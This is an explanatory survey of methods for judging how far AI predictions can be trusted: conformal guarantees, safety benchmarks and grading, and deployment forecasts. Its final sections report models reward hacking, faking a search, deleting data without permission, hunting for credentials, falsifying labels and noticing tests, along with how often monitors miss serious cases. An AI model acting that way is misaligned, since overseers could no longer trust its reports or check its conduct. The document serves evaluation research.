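A picture that a classifier labels "cat" has a trust score of 3/2 = 1.5 if the nearest cat is at distance 2 and the nearest example of another class is at distance 3. A score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one, so the prediction may be wrong. The method works with any trained classifier. On large datasets, Jiang and colleagues skipped step 1 and still got reasonable results.

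"To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier" proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, a prediction with a high trust score probably agrees with that of the best possible classifier, and one with a low score probably disagrees. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes on ambiguous inputs.

In experiments, the trust score identified correct predictions better than the model's confidence did when inputs had few or moderately many features. Inputs with very many features, such as images, were harder because distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of similarity. The score generally worked better when it used distances between features from a network's later layers, but it then depends on the same network whose prediction it is supposed to check.

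### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

The trust score is a ratio of distances, so distances of 3 and 2 give the same score as 300 and 200. In the second case the input is unlike anything in the training data, and perhaps none of the classes fits. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs has to label even a picture of a lorry as one or the other.

A detector that flags only low-confidence predictions is simple but often misses such inputs. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying an input by 10 multiplies every class score by 10. If the scores for two classes were 1 and 0, the confidence rises from 73% to 99.995%, although the new input may be far outside the training data. Other detectors therefore measure how far the input's internal features are from those of the nearest training examples, or how much separately trained models disagree.

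Evaluators test a detector on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and usually report the AUROC and the FPR95. The AUROC here is the probability that an unfamiliar input gets a higher warning score than a familiar one. The FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs.

Neither number reflects how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose the FPR95 is 20% and 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar. The detector flags 80 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so 86% of its warnings are false alarms. Both numbers depend on which unfamiliar inputs are in the test. A detector that separates animal photographs from handwritten digits may still accept a photograph of an animal that isn't among the model's classes.

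### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. The split version uses a calibration set of labelled examples that were not used in training.

Each calibration example gets a score that is high when the model does badly, such as 1 minus the probability the model gives to the true class. With n scores and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 999 scores and α = 10%, this is the 900th smallest. For a new input, the prediction set contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

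If the 900th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 15%. For a new image to which the model assigns probabilities of 60% for "cat", 30% for "fox" and 10% for "dog", the set contains "cat" and "fox".

The proof requires the 999 calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 1,000 is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. We assume for now that no two scores are equal.

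- By exchangeability, the score of the new example's true class is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the scores.
- That score is at or below the 900th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 900 or lower.
- The probability of this is 900/1,000, so the set contains the true class 90% of the time.

If scores can be equal, the probability that the prediction set contains the true class is at least 90%. The proof doesn't depend on the model, so a bad model has the same guarantee but produces larger sets. For example, if a model scored ten classes at random, its sets would contain nine classes on average.

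### Why the guarantee is marginal

The 90% is an average over new inputs and calibration sets. Suppose 90% of inputs are easy and their prediction sets contain the right answer 98% of the time, while the sets for the remaining hard inputs contain it only 18% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the sets for hard inputs usually miss the right answer.

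The size of a set doesn't solve this problem. If half of all sets contain a single class and are right 80% of the time, and the larger sets are always right, the average is again 90%. A user who gets a single class can't assume it is 90% likely to be correct.

The true coverage also depends on which examples are in the calibration set. With 999 independent calibration examples and no tied scores, it will be between about 88% and 92% for 19 out of 20 calibration sets. With 99 examples, the range is much wider.

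### Conformal risk control

Some errors are a matter of degree. For example, a program that marks tumours on a scan may miss 5% or 50% of a tumour's area. Conformal risk control limits the average of any loss that has a known maximum and doesn't rise as a setting λ becomes more cautious. In this example, the loss is the share of the tumour missed, and the program marks a larger area when λ is more cautious.

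Zargarbashi and colleagues give the rule for choosing λ. It is the least cautious setting for which

(sum of the n calibration losses + highest possible loss)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 calibration scans, a maximum loss of 1 and α = 10%, the calibration losses can total at most 99. If the loss is 1 when a set misses the true class and 0 otherwise, this allows 99 misses, which puts the threshold at the 900th smallest score, as before.

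The proof is also similar. If we knew the new example's loss, we could choose the least cautious λ that keeps the average over all 1,000 examples at or below 10%. By exchangeability, the new example's expected loss would then be at most 10%. We don't know that loss, but the rule uses the highest possible value in its place, so the resulting λ is at least as cautious. The guarantee is marginal, for the same reasons as above.

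### C-SafeGen

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies related methods to language models. In its generation algorithm, claim-based stream decoding, a guardrail model estimates the probability that the text so far is safe after each sentence or similar unit. If the estimate is too low, the algorithm deletes the last unit and generates a replacement. If repeated attempts fail, it perturbs the model's stored internal values to encourage a different continuation.

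The risk of an answer is 1 minus the guardrail's probability that it is safe. To bound it, the evaluator runs the system on N calibration prompts and computes their average risk a. One upper bound is the value b above a that solves

a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) = ln(1/δ)/N,

where δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. C-SafeGen also computes a bound from the binomial distribution and uses the lower of the two. With 500 prompts, an average risk of 0.10 and δ = 5%, the result is just under 0.14.

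The proof bounds only the average risk, although the theorem's wording suggests that 95% of individual answers have a risk below the bound. If one answer in ten has a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0, the average risk is 0.1, which is below the bound of 0.14, but 10% of answers exceed the bound.

C-SafeGen can also certify that a group of generation settings stays within a chosen risk limit. It tests each setting separately and divides δ among the tests, since checking many settings gives more chances for an unsafe one to pass by luck. With 20 settings and δ = 5%, each test's error rate can be at most 0.25%.

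Kang and colleagues tested six ways of generating text on harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with added text designed to make the model comply. They report using Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-13B, though Meta's Llama 3.1 series has no 13B version. Claim-based stream decoding had the lowest average risk and the lowest bounds, which were close to the average risk on test prompts. With a risk limit of 0.10, every certified setting stayed below the limit in testing, and stricter checking lowered the risk further. Each answer took about 7 seconds, or under 5 when the guardrail reused its earlier calculations, compared with more than 40 seconds for generating ten answers and keeping the safest.

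These results depend heavily on the guardrail, which both steers the text and measures its risk. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are harmful, and the guardrail catches 90% of these and never flags a harmless one. Rewriting every flagged answer until it passes leaves 2.4% of the answers harmful, but the guardrail rates every answer as low risk. Checking a sample of approved answers with an independent judge or human labels could reveal the harmful ones.

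The attacks were also weaker than they could have been. The added text was optimised against the language model alone, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an attacker also tries to fool the guardrail. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of prompts or attacks can invalidate the bound.

Without the disturbance step, the algorithm does not in general produce the same distribution as sampling whole answers and discarding those the guardrail rejects, although they state a theorem that it does. Suppose a model begins its answer with A or B equally often, and both beginnings are safe, but only 10% of the continuations after A are safe, compared with 90% after B. Then 10% of safe whole answers begin with A, but half of the algorithm's answers do, because it rewrites only the last unit. This error doesn't affect the risk bound, which depends only on the measured risks.

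### Distribution shift and deliberate manipulation

Conformal guarantees fail when new inputs stop being exchangeable with the calibration examples. In the earlier example with easy and hard inputs, the sets contained the right answer 90% of the time because only one input in ten was hard. If half of the inputs become hard, coverage falls to 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 58%. Calibration also worsens when the inputs change, as the tests of language models on easy and hard questions showed. Operators therefore have to watch for drift and recalibrate with new labelled data.

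An attacker can raise the confidence of a wrong answer. If the score in the linear example from the first section is the logarithm of the odds between the two classes, the point (2, 1) has a score of 4 and a confidence of 98.2%. Moving it 1.6 straight toward the border, twice the distance to it, gives a score of −4 and the same 98.2% confidence in the wrong class. A confidence threshold would stop an attacker who moves the point only slightly past the border, where confidence is low, but not one who can move it further.

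The same kind of change can push the right answer out of a conformal set. One remedy is to replace each calibration loss with the highest loss in the perturbation set. This restores the guarantee when an attacker changes clean inputs within that set, but finding the highest loss is a verification problem. The proxy certificates described earlier use random noise to avoid much of this computation.

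*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that a model's owner can also manipulate its confidence to hide errors or deny people service while keeping its accuracy high. A lender could artificially lower its model's confidence for one group of applicants and use this as a reason to turn them away. The proposed defence combines a calibration audit with cryptographic proof that the audited model is the one in use. The audit can detect the manipulation because the model's predictions for that group are correct far more often than its confidence implies, but only if the audit data include enough people from the group.

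## Combined trustworthiness scores

Robustness, harmful output and calibration each need their own metric, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. In a 2024 test of 11 language models by Cecchini and colleagues, GPT-4 had the highest robustness score (0.91 out of 1), while Llama 2 7B had the highest score for avoiding toxic text (0.98). Mistral 7B did well on robustness but got only 0.39 for avoiding toxic text.

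Training that improves one property can damage others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes an experiment by Kemmerzell and Schreiner, who trained image classifiers on four sets of face data and tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time. Adding noise during training to protect privacy lowered accuracy by up to 33 percentage points and also reduced fairness and explainability. None of the methods improved all four properties. Some researchers therefore test many properties together and often combine the results into one score or grade.

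### How a suite is built

A suite of this kind needs a list of properties (its dimensions), test items for each one, a judge to score the answers, and a rule for combining the scores. DecodingTrust (2023) was one of the first for commercial language models. According to *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), DecodingTrust tested GPT models for toxicity, stereotypes, adversarial robustness, performance on unfamiliar inputs, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. TrustLLM followed in 2024. It covered 16 models and six dimensions, according to *TrustLDM* (2026).

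Many newer suites concentrate on one field. *SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025) tests the truthfulness, adversarial robustness, safety and ethics of models for scientific work. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) tests 12 models for use in mental health, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Two of the 12 are, like the judge, OpenAI models, so any bias in GPT-4.1 towards the style of its own family would inflate their scores.

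HELM Safety, a general suite, averages five benchmarks, including one on social bias and one that checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. Most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, so it is hard to tell the best ones apart.

### AILuminate

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crime and unqualified financial advice. MLCommons gives each system 12,000 private prompts per language in the official test and publishes another 12,000 for practice. Several language models judge the responses, and people check a small share of those judgments.

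In *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), most grades depend on how often a system's answers break the rules compared with those of a reference system. The reference is the worse of the two best systems with open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last column shows what the grades would mean if 2% of the reference's answers broke the rules.

| Grade | Rule | Violations, with a reference of 2% |
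|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | 1–3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference | 3–6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | 6% or more |

A system's grade can therefore fall without any change in its answers, because a better reference raises the standard for everyone.

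Ghosh and colleagues designed the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so the judges raise many false alarms, which pull every system's grade towards Good. The paper argues that this affects the grades much less than the raw scores because the reference has the same bias, but a shared bias doesn't cancel out of a ratio. Suppose the judges catch every violation and wrongly flag 2% of harmless answers. If the reference's true rate is 1%, its measured rate is 2.98%. A system with a true rate of 3% has a measured rate of 4.94%, so its ratio falls from 3 to 1.66 and its grade rises from Poor to Fair. For a system with a true rate of 0.4%, the ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the grade falls from Very Good to Good. With 2% false alarms, even a perfectly safe system couldn't earn Excellent.

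MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* graded 15 systems, mostly built on models from 2024. Four received Very Good, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small open model Gemma 2 9b. Eight received Good, two Fair and one Poor. Mistral Large received Fair on its own and Good with an output filter, so a grade applies to the whole system, not just the model.

MLCommons also leaves out systems whose providers prohibit testing or ask it to omit their results. One of its later reports lists three such systems, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia. If providers tend to withdraw weak systems, the published grades make the industry look safer than it is.

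Each prompt is a single message imitating a user with little or moderate expertise. Ghosh and colleagues say an expert using adaptive attacks would get a much higher rate of unsafe answers. Results from a draft jailbreak version of AILuminate support this, since nearly every system scored lower under attack, some by a full grade or more. MLCommons didn't name the systems.

### Results from late 2026

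On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with Nvidia. It lists the result for each benchmark separately. The table shows three of the newest models. The first two columns give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with weapons. The last column gives the share of runs in which a model cheated on an ordinary task (reward hacking).

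| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Astra has the lowest rate in every column, so it would come first of the three under any weighting of these results. Other tests have different leaders. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for reward hacking, but two Google models were the hardest to compromise by prompt injection, at 2.3% and 2.5%. Those two rates are for 15 attacks, while the weapons figures are for one attempt, so averaging them would mix different quantities.

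Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI developers, which gives it an interest in good relations with the companies it ranks. It says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. Although it has a partnership with Nvidia, it reported that an Nvidia model had the worst prompt injection result, 94.3%.

### How weights decide a ranking

Suppose system A scores 0.90 for robustness and 0.50 for privacy, and system B scores 0.60 and 0.75. The winner depends on how the suite combines the scores:

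| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.675 |
| Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.620 | 0.705 |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With a weighted average, A scores higher if robustness has a weight above 5/11, or about 0.45. The data don't determine the right weight. A hospital may care more about privacy, and a company that filters spam may care more about robustness.

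The difficulty of the test items also acts as a weight. If harder privacy questions halved both systems' privacy scores, A's lead at equal weights would grow from 0.025 to 0.0875, although neither system had changed.

The number of items in each category also affects a combined score. AILuminate's overall grade counts all violating answers equally, and its prompts are spread evenly over the hazards. Help with a weapon of mass destruction therefore counts as much as medical advice without a disclaimer. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, so users can give more weight to the ones that matter to them.

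The choice of weights sometimes has little effect on a ranking. In a preliminary ranking from early 2026, EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, the overall scores match the plain average of the three scores shown for each model. Claude Opus 4.6 has 71, 100 and 66, which average 79, and GPT-5.5 has 59, 100 and 68, which average 76. GPT-5.5 would overtake Opus only if the last score counted more than six times as much as the first. The top five models all score 100 in the middle column, which raises their averages but doesn't affect their order.

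### Fairness between groups

Even the score for one dimension, such as fairness, can depend on a choice between conflicting measures. Suppose a bank's model approves or rejects loans for two groups of applicants. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups. Equalised odds requires the same error rates, so the model must approve the same share of the people who would repay in each group, and the same share of those who wouldn't.

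In this example, the model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of the others in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Approved and would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved and would not repay | 10 | 16 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 32% |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 80% | 50% |

The model fails demographic parity because the share of people who would repay (the base rate) differs between the groups. It also fails predictive parity, which requires approved applicants to be equally likely to repay in both groups.

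No adjustment can satisfy all three requirements. Let p be a group's base rate, t the share of good borrowers the model approves, and f the share of bad ones. The approval rate is

pt + (1 − p)f = f + p(t − f).

Equalised odds makes t and f the same for both groups. If p differs between the groups, their approval rates can then be equal only if t = f, which means the model approves good and bad borrowers equally often. The share of approved applicants who would repay is then p, so predictive parity fails. The only exception is a model that approves nobody.

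Even a perfect model would approve 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, satisfying equalised odds and predictive parity but leaving a 30-point gap in approval rates. Designers of a suite that reports a single fairness score have to choose among these requirements, and Stanford HAI notes that a measure suited to hiring may not suit medical diagnosis. Suites for language models often use other measures, such as questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes.

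### Privacy bounds from proofs and audits

Differential privacy, which Lecuyer and colleagues adapted to certify image classifiers, was designed to protect the people in a dataset. When a model is trained with differential privacy, one person's record can change the probability of any resulting model by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Engineers achieve this by limiting each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise. They can then prove a value of ε from the amount of noise and the number of steps.

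A smaller ε gives more protection. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 when ε = 1 but about 3,000 when ε = 8, a bound so loose that it guarantees very little protection.

The proven ε is an upper bound on leakage, and an attack can provide a lower bound. In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether a certain record was in the training data. Let T be the chance that the attacker says "yes" when the record was there, and F the chance of a "yes" when it wasn't. Differential privacy requires T to be at most e^ε × F + δ, so

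ε ≥ ln((T − δ)/F).

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a record and 1,000 without it, and the attack classifies the record as present in 200 of the first group and 10 of the second. If δ is negligible, the estimates T = 0.20 and F = 0.01 give a lower bound on ε of ln 20, or about 3.0. Allowing for sampling error with Clopper-Pearson intervals reduces T to 0.176 and raises F to 0.018, which lowers the bound to about 2.3 with 95% confidence.

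If the engineers proved ε = 8, the smallest value that holds is probably between 2.3 and 8. A wide gap between the two may come from a loose proof or a weak attack, as with certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. If the lower bound were above 8, either the proof or the software would almost certainly contain an error.

The noise added for differential privacy can also affect other dimensions of trustworthiness. Rabanser found that many methods for estimating a model's uncertainty get worse under differential privacy. In a study of Alzheimer's scans that Stanford HAI describes, stronger privacy protection lowered accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, with larger drops at hospitals that had less data.

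AILuminate's privacy category measures whether a model's answers contain sensitive personal information that isn't public. A model could pass that test and still reveal, through small differences in its confidence, whose records it was trained on.

### Safety scores and general capability

A safety score may also rise simply because a model becomes more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely the two go together:

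1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and put them on a common scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varied most between models. It accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used it as the capability score.
3. They computed the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark.

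Two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with general capability. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so these two behaved much like additional capability tests. The correlations with training compute were almost the same. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher score as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

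The estimates are rough because with only 26 models, a correlation of 0.62 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. A high correlation doesn't prove that capability causes the safety score, since companies that spend more on training may also spend more on safety. A benchmark with a low correlation isn't necessarily a good one, as the paper acknowledges.

Other results suggest that the pattern varies between benchmarks. Gemma 2 9b got a better AILuminate grade than GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B, a model about 45 times its size. *TrustLDM* cites a 2024 study by Mo and colleagues in which more capable open models were not always more trustworthy. By contrast, Herron and colleagues found that general-purpose models beat science-specialised ones on all four dimensions, but they tested only seven models and can't separate the effect of capability from that of safety training. None of these comparisons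 repeats the correlation analysis. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, which would show developers when a score might rise without any safety work.

### Whether the items measure the named property

A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests. Scale AI's *Fortress* therefore pairs each harmful request with a similar harmless one, and reports the risk of harmful answers and the rate of unnecessary refusals separately.

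Refusal doesn't reliably show that a model has recognised a danger. AIM Intelligence (2026), which sells AI safety tools, calls it an "illusion of safety" when a model avoids a question without identifying the risk. Its benchmark covers local risks in ten countries, such as fraud involving South Korea's lump-sum rental deposits. Conversely, in a test of 600 chemistry questions described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models usually answered even when they had flagged a question as having possible harmful uses.

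Ghosh and colleagues point out another weakness of AILuminate's hazard grades, which count each violation under the category of the prompt rather than that of the answer. If a prompt about defamation leads to instructions for fraud, the violation counts as defamation. They are considering classifying the answers instead.

### Contamination and training to the test

Developers can raise a score without making a model safer by training it on the test items, either deliberately or because the items were in data collected from the web. *TrustLDM* argues that suites with fixed items are very vulnerable to this. MLCommons, Gray Swan and Scale AI keep some or all of their prompts private. Having both public and private prompts also helps detect such training. If a system gave 24 violating answers to AILuminate's 12,000 practice prompts and 240 to the 12,000 private ones, the developer would probably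 have trained it on the practice set.

MLCommons also keeps the identity of its judges secret. A developer who had the same judges could use them to filter every answer and get a perfect score for an imperfect system. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from independently measuring the judges' errors, which are the largest source of uncertainty that Ghosh and colleagues have observed.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) uses such weaknesses to score the benchmark itself. The project began with a list of problems that MLCommons' developers had found in an early version of their test and that could have given users a false sense of safety.

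When a model runs on its provider's servers, the provider receives the private prompts during the test. Replacing the prompts regularly would limit the harm from this exposure, but new prompts won't help if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently in use.

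## Evidence from systems in use

Most of the results so far come from tests that developers and researchers ran before release or outside normal use. There is much less evidence on how well these tests predict a model's behaviour in use, partly because operators often don't know the right answers and few publish the errors they find.

### Accuracy on new test sets and at new sites

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing classifiers lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the original tests were still a good guide to which model was better.

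The accuracy loss depended heavily on how the researchers chose the images. When they kept the images that human annotators most consistently matched to their labels, average accuracy was about two points higher than on the original ImageNet test. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet loss to noise in the annotators' choices, which had made the new images harder than intended. Correcting for this noise reduced the unexplained loss from 11.7 points to 3.6.

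A model can become much less accurate when it is used at a new site. In *WILDS* (2021), a collection of tests for natural distribution shift, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a classifier to find tumours in tissue images from three hospitals. It was 93.2% accurate on other images from those hospitals but 70.3% on images from a new one.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals were using. The developer had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for ranking patients with sepsis above those without. They measured 0.63 at the hospital they studied. The system raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed two thirds of those who had sepsis.

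### Estimating accuracy without labels

Hospitals could detect a loss of accuracy sooner if they could estimate a model's accuracy before the right answers are known. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for this. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on labelled validation data. The evaluator finds the confidence threshold that 80% of those examples exceed, say 0.7. If 65% of new inputs exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy on them is 65%. In the paper's experiments, the estimates were two to four times more accurate than those from earlier methods.

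Another method, from *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), estimates accuracy on new inputs by comparing the predictions of several networks. For many kinds of shift, the relationship between agreement on familiar inputs and agreement on new ones is almost the same as the relationship for accuracy. If pairs of networks that agree on 90% of familiar inputs agree on 75% of new ones, a network with 90% accuracy on familiar inputs should have about 75% accuracy on new ones.

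Both methods need assumptions about the shift, and Garg and colleagues prove that every method needs some. Suppose a bank's applicants look the same as last year, but many more default because of a recession. The model's accuracy falls, but its inputs, its confidences and its agreement with other models stay the same.

Drift detectors have the same limitation because they only test whether recent inputs or outputs differ from older ones. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) compared several detectors in *Failing Loudly* and got the best overall results by running a statistical test on a classifier's output probabilities. One such test, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. To be significant at the 5% level, the gap must exceed about 14 percentage points with 200 inputs in each sample, but only about 0.6 points with 100,000. A busy service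 will therefore get alarms about changes that have no effect on accuracy.

Labelling a small random sample of recent inputs avoids these assumptions. If a model is 80% accurate, 400 labels are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about four points, and so to detect a drop as large as the one in the tissue images.

### Forecasts from real conversations

For language models, the most direct comparison between forecasts and later behaviour comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take random conversations with an existing model, delete everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next answer. A judge, GPT-5 Thinking, labels each answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. After release, the same judge labels real answers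 from the new model.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers, software developers' traffic, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data. The rates therefore describe only part of what the models do.

The main test was on GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, but they had updated the method after the model's release, so these weren't strictly pre-release forecasts. They compared the predictions with two simpler ones, one from a test made of difficult prompts and one that assumed each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The table gives the number of categories in which the simulation was closer to the real rate.

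| Alternative prediction | Real rate changed by a factor below 1.5 | Real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts | 2 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Previous model's rate | 3 of 9 | 8 of 11 |

Over all 20 categories, the simulation was no better than assuming that nothing would change. It was useful mainly for predicting larger changes. Across several releases, in the categories that the difficult prompts cover, it predicted the direction of these changes correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, which is little better than chance.

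The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

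Using the same judge before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can also hide the judge's mistakes. If the judge misses half of a certain kind of harm both times, the forecast and the observed rate can agree while both are half the true rate. Like any plain sampling, the simulation will also usually miss very rare failures.

### Rates in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI now publishes forecasts of this kind in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that 56 in 100,000 of the model's answers would break the harassment policy. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) put the rate at 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are for the models without the filters that OpenAI adds in use.

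OpenAI had changed its method in between, so the apparent sixfold improvement doesn't compare like with like. When it simulated both models in the same way, it predicted about the same overall rate of forbidden content for both. Two categories changed significantly: sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and bad answers about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of comparisons. At that level, ten comparisons could produce about one false alarm on average even if nothing had changed.

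On OpenAI's set of difficult prompts for sexual content, GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to 5.6% of the prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol to 5.2%. The failure rate is about 75 times the forecast for ordinary traffic, and it fell slightly between the two models, while the forecast was for a rise. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent normal use.

The cards contain little evidence on whether the forecasts came true. OpenAI says it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because the method had changed too much, and that it will prioritise such checks in future. It did test how well the simulation reproduces known rates for GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. These figures measure the simulation's quality, so they exclude errors caused by changes in what users ask.

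One forecast did get some confirmation. The simulation of coding work inside OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of employees' actual use of GPT-5.6 Sol found an increase of similar size.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the newest large comparison, which covers 54,218 simulated coding tasks. The monitor flagged a serious action in 34 of them for Astra (0.063%) and in 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

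The monitor's error rate also matters. In tests for the GPT-5.5 card, it caught 97.6% of serious cases, but OpenAI had only 21 real examples, each judged ten times. To simulate an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, the testers removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, although it rated 95% of them at the next level down or higher. At the time, human reviewers mainly read the cases rated serious.

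### Forecasts by outsiders

Only the developer has recent private conversations, but outsiders can run the same simulation on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that predictions from WildChat were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average, and that 95% were within a factor of 11.

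The method's errors were about 37 times larger on six categories linked to tool use and longer tasks. Most WildChat conversations are short, and few involve such tasks. An outsider can therefore roughly estimate how often a chatbot gives a forbidden answer, but not how an agent will behave when working with someone's files.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies, using an OpenAI model to judge 10,000 answers from each. For 11 of the models, they compared the ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's program for generating test conversations. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This is encouraging, but as they point out, both rankings may mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts, and so may contain little information about rare and serious ones.

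### Models that recognise a test

A test can use realistic prompts and still mislead if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real or from tests. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests, and mislabelled 5.4% of the real ones as tests. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

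Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about being tested while working. The next table shows the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be being tested. The figures come from OpenAI's Astra card, which also describes tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator.

| Setting | Model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original coding tasks inside OpenAI | Several models | 0.76% |
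| Simulated coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

Serious misbehaviour is so rare that even a small effect of test awareness could change the comparison. Suppose Astra would have done something serious in 1% of the simulated tasks that it suspected were tests, but held back because of that suspicion. Its true rate would then be about 0.16% instead of 0.063%, and higher than the rate measured for Sol. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. This is fairly good evidence that awareness doesn't explain the improvement. However, those tasks could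 still include some that Astra suspected were tests without writing it down, and OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

Apollo was more cautious. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that, given so much awareness and only three days of testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

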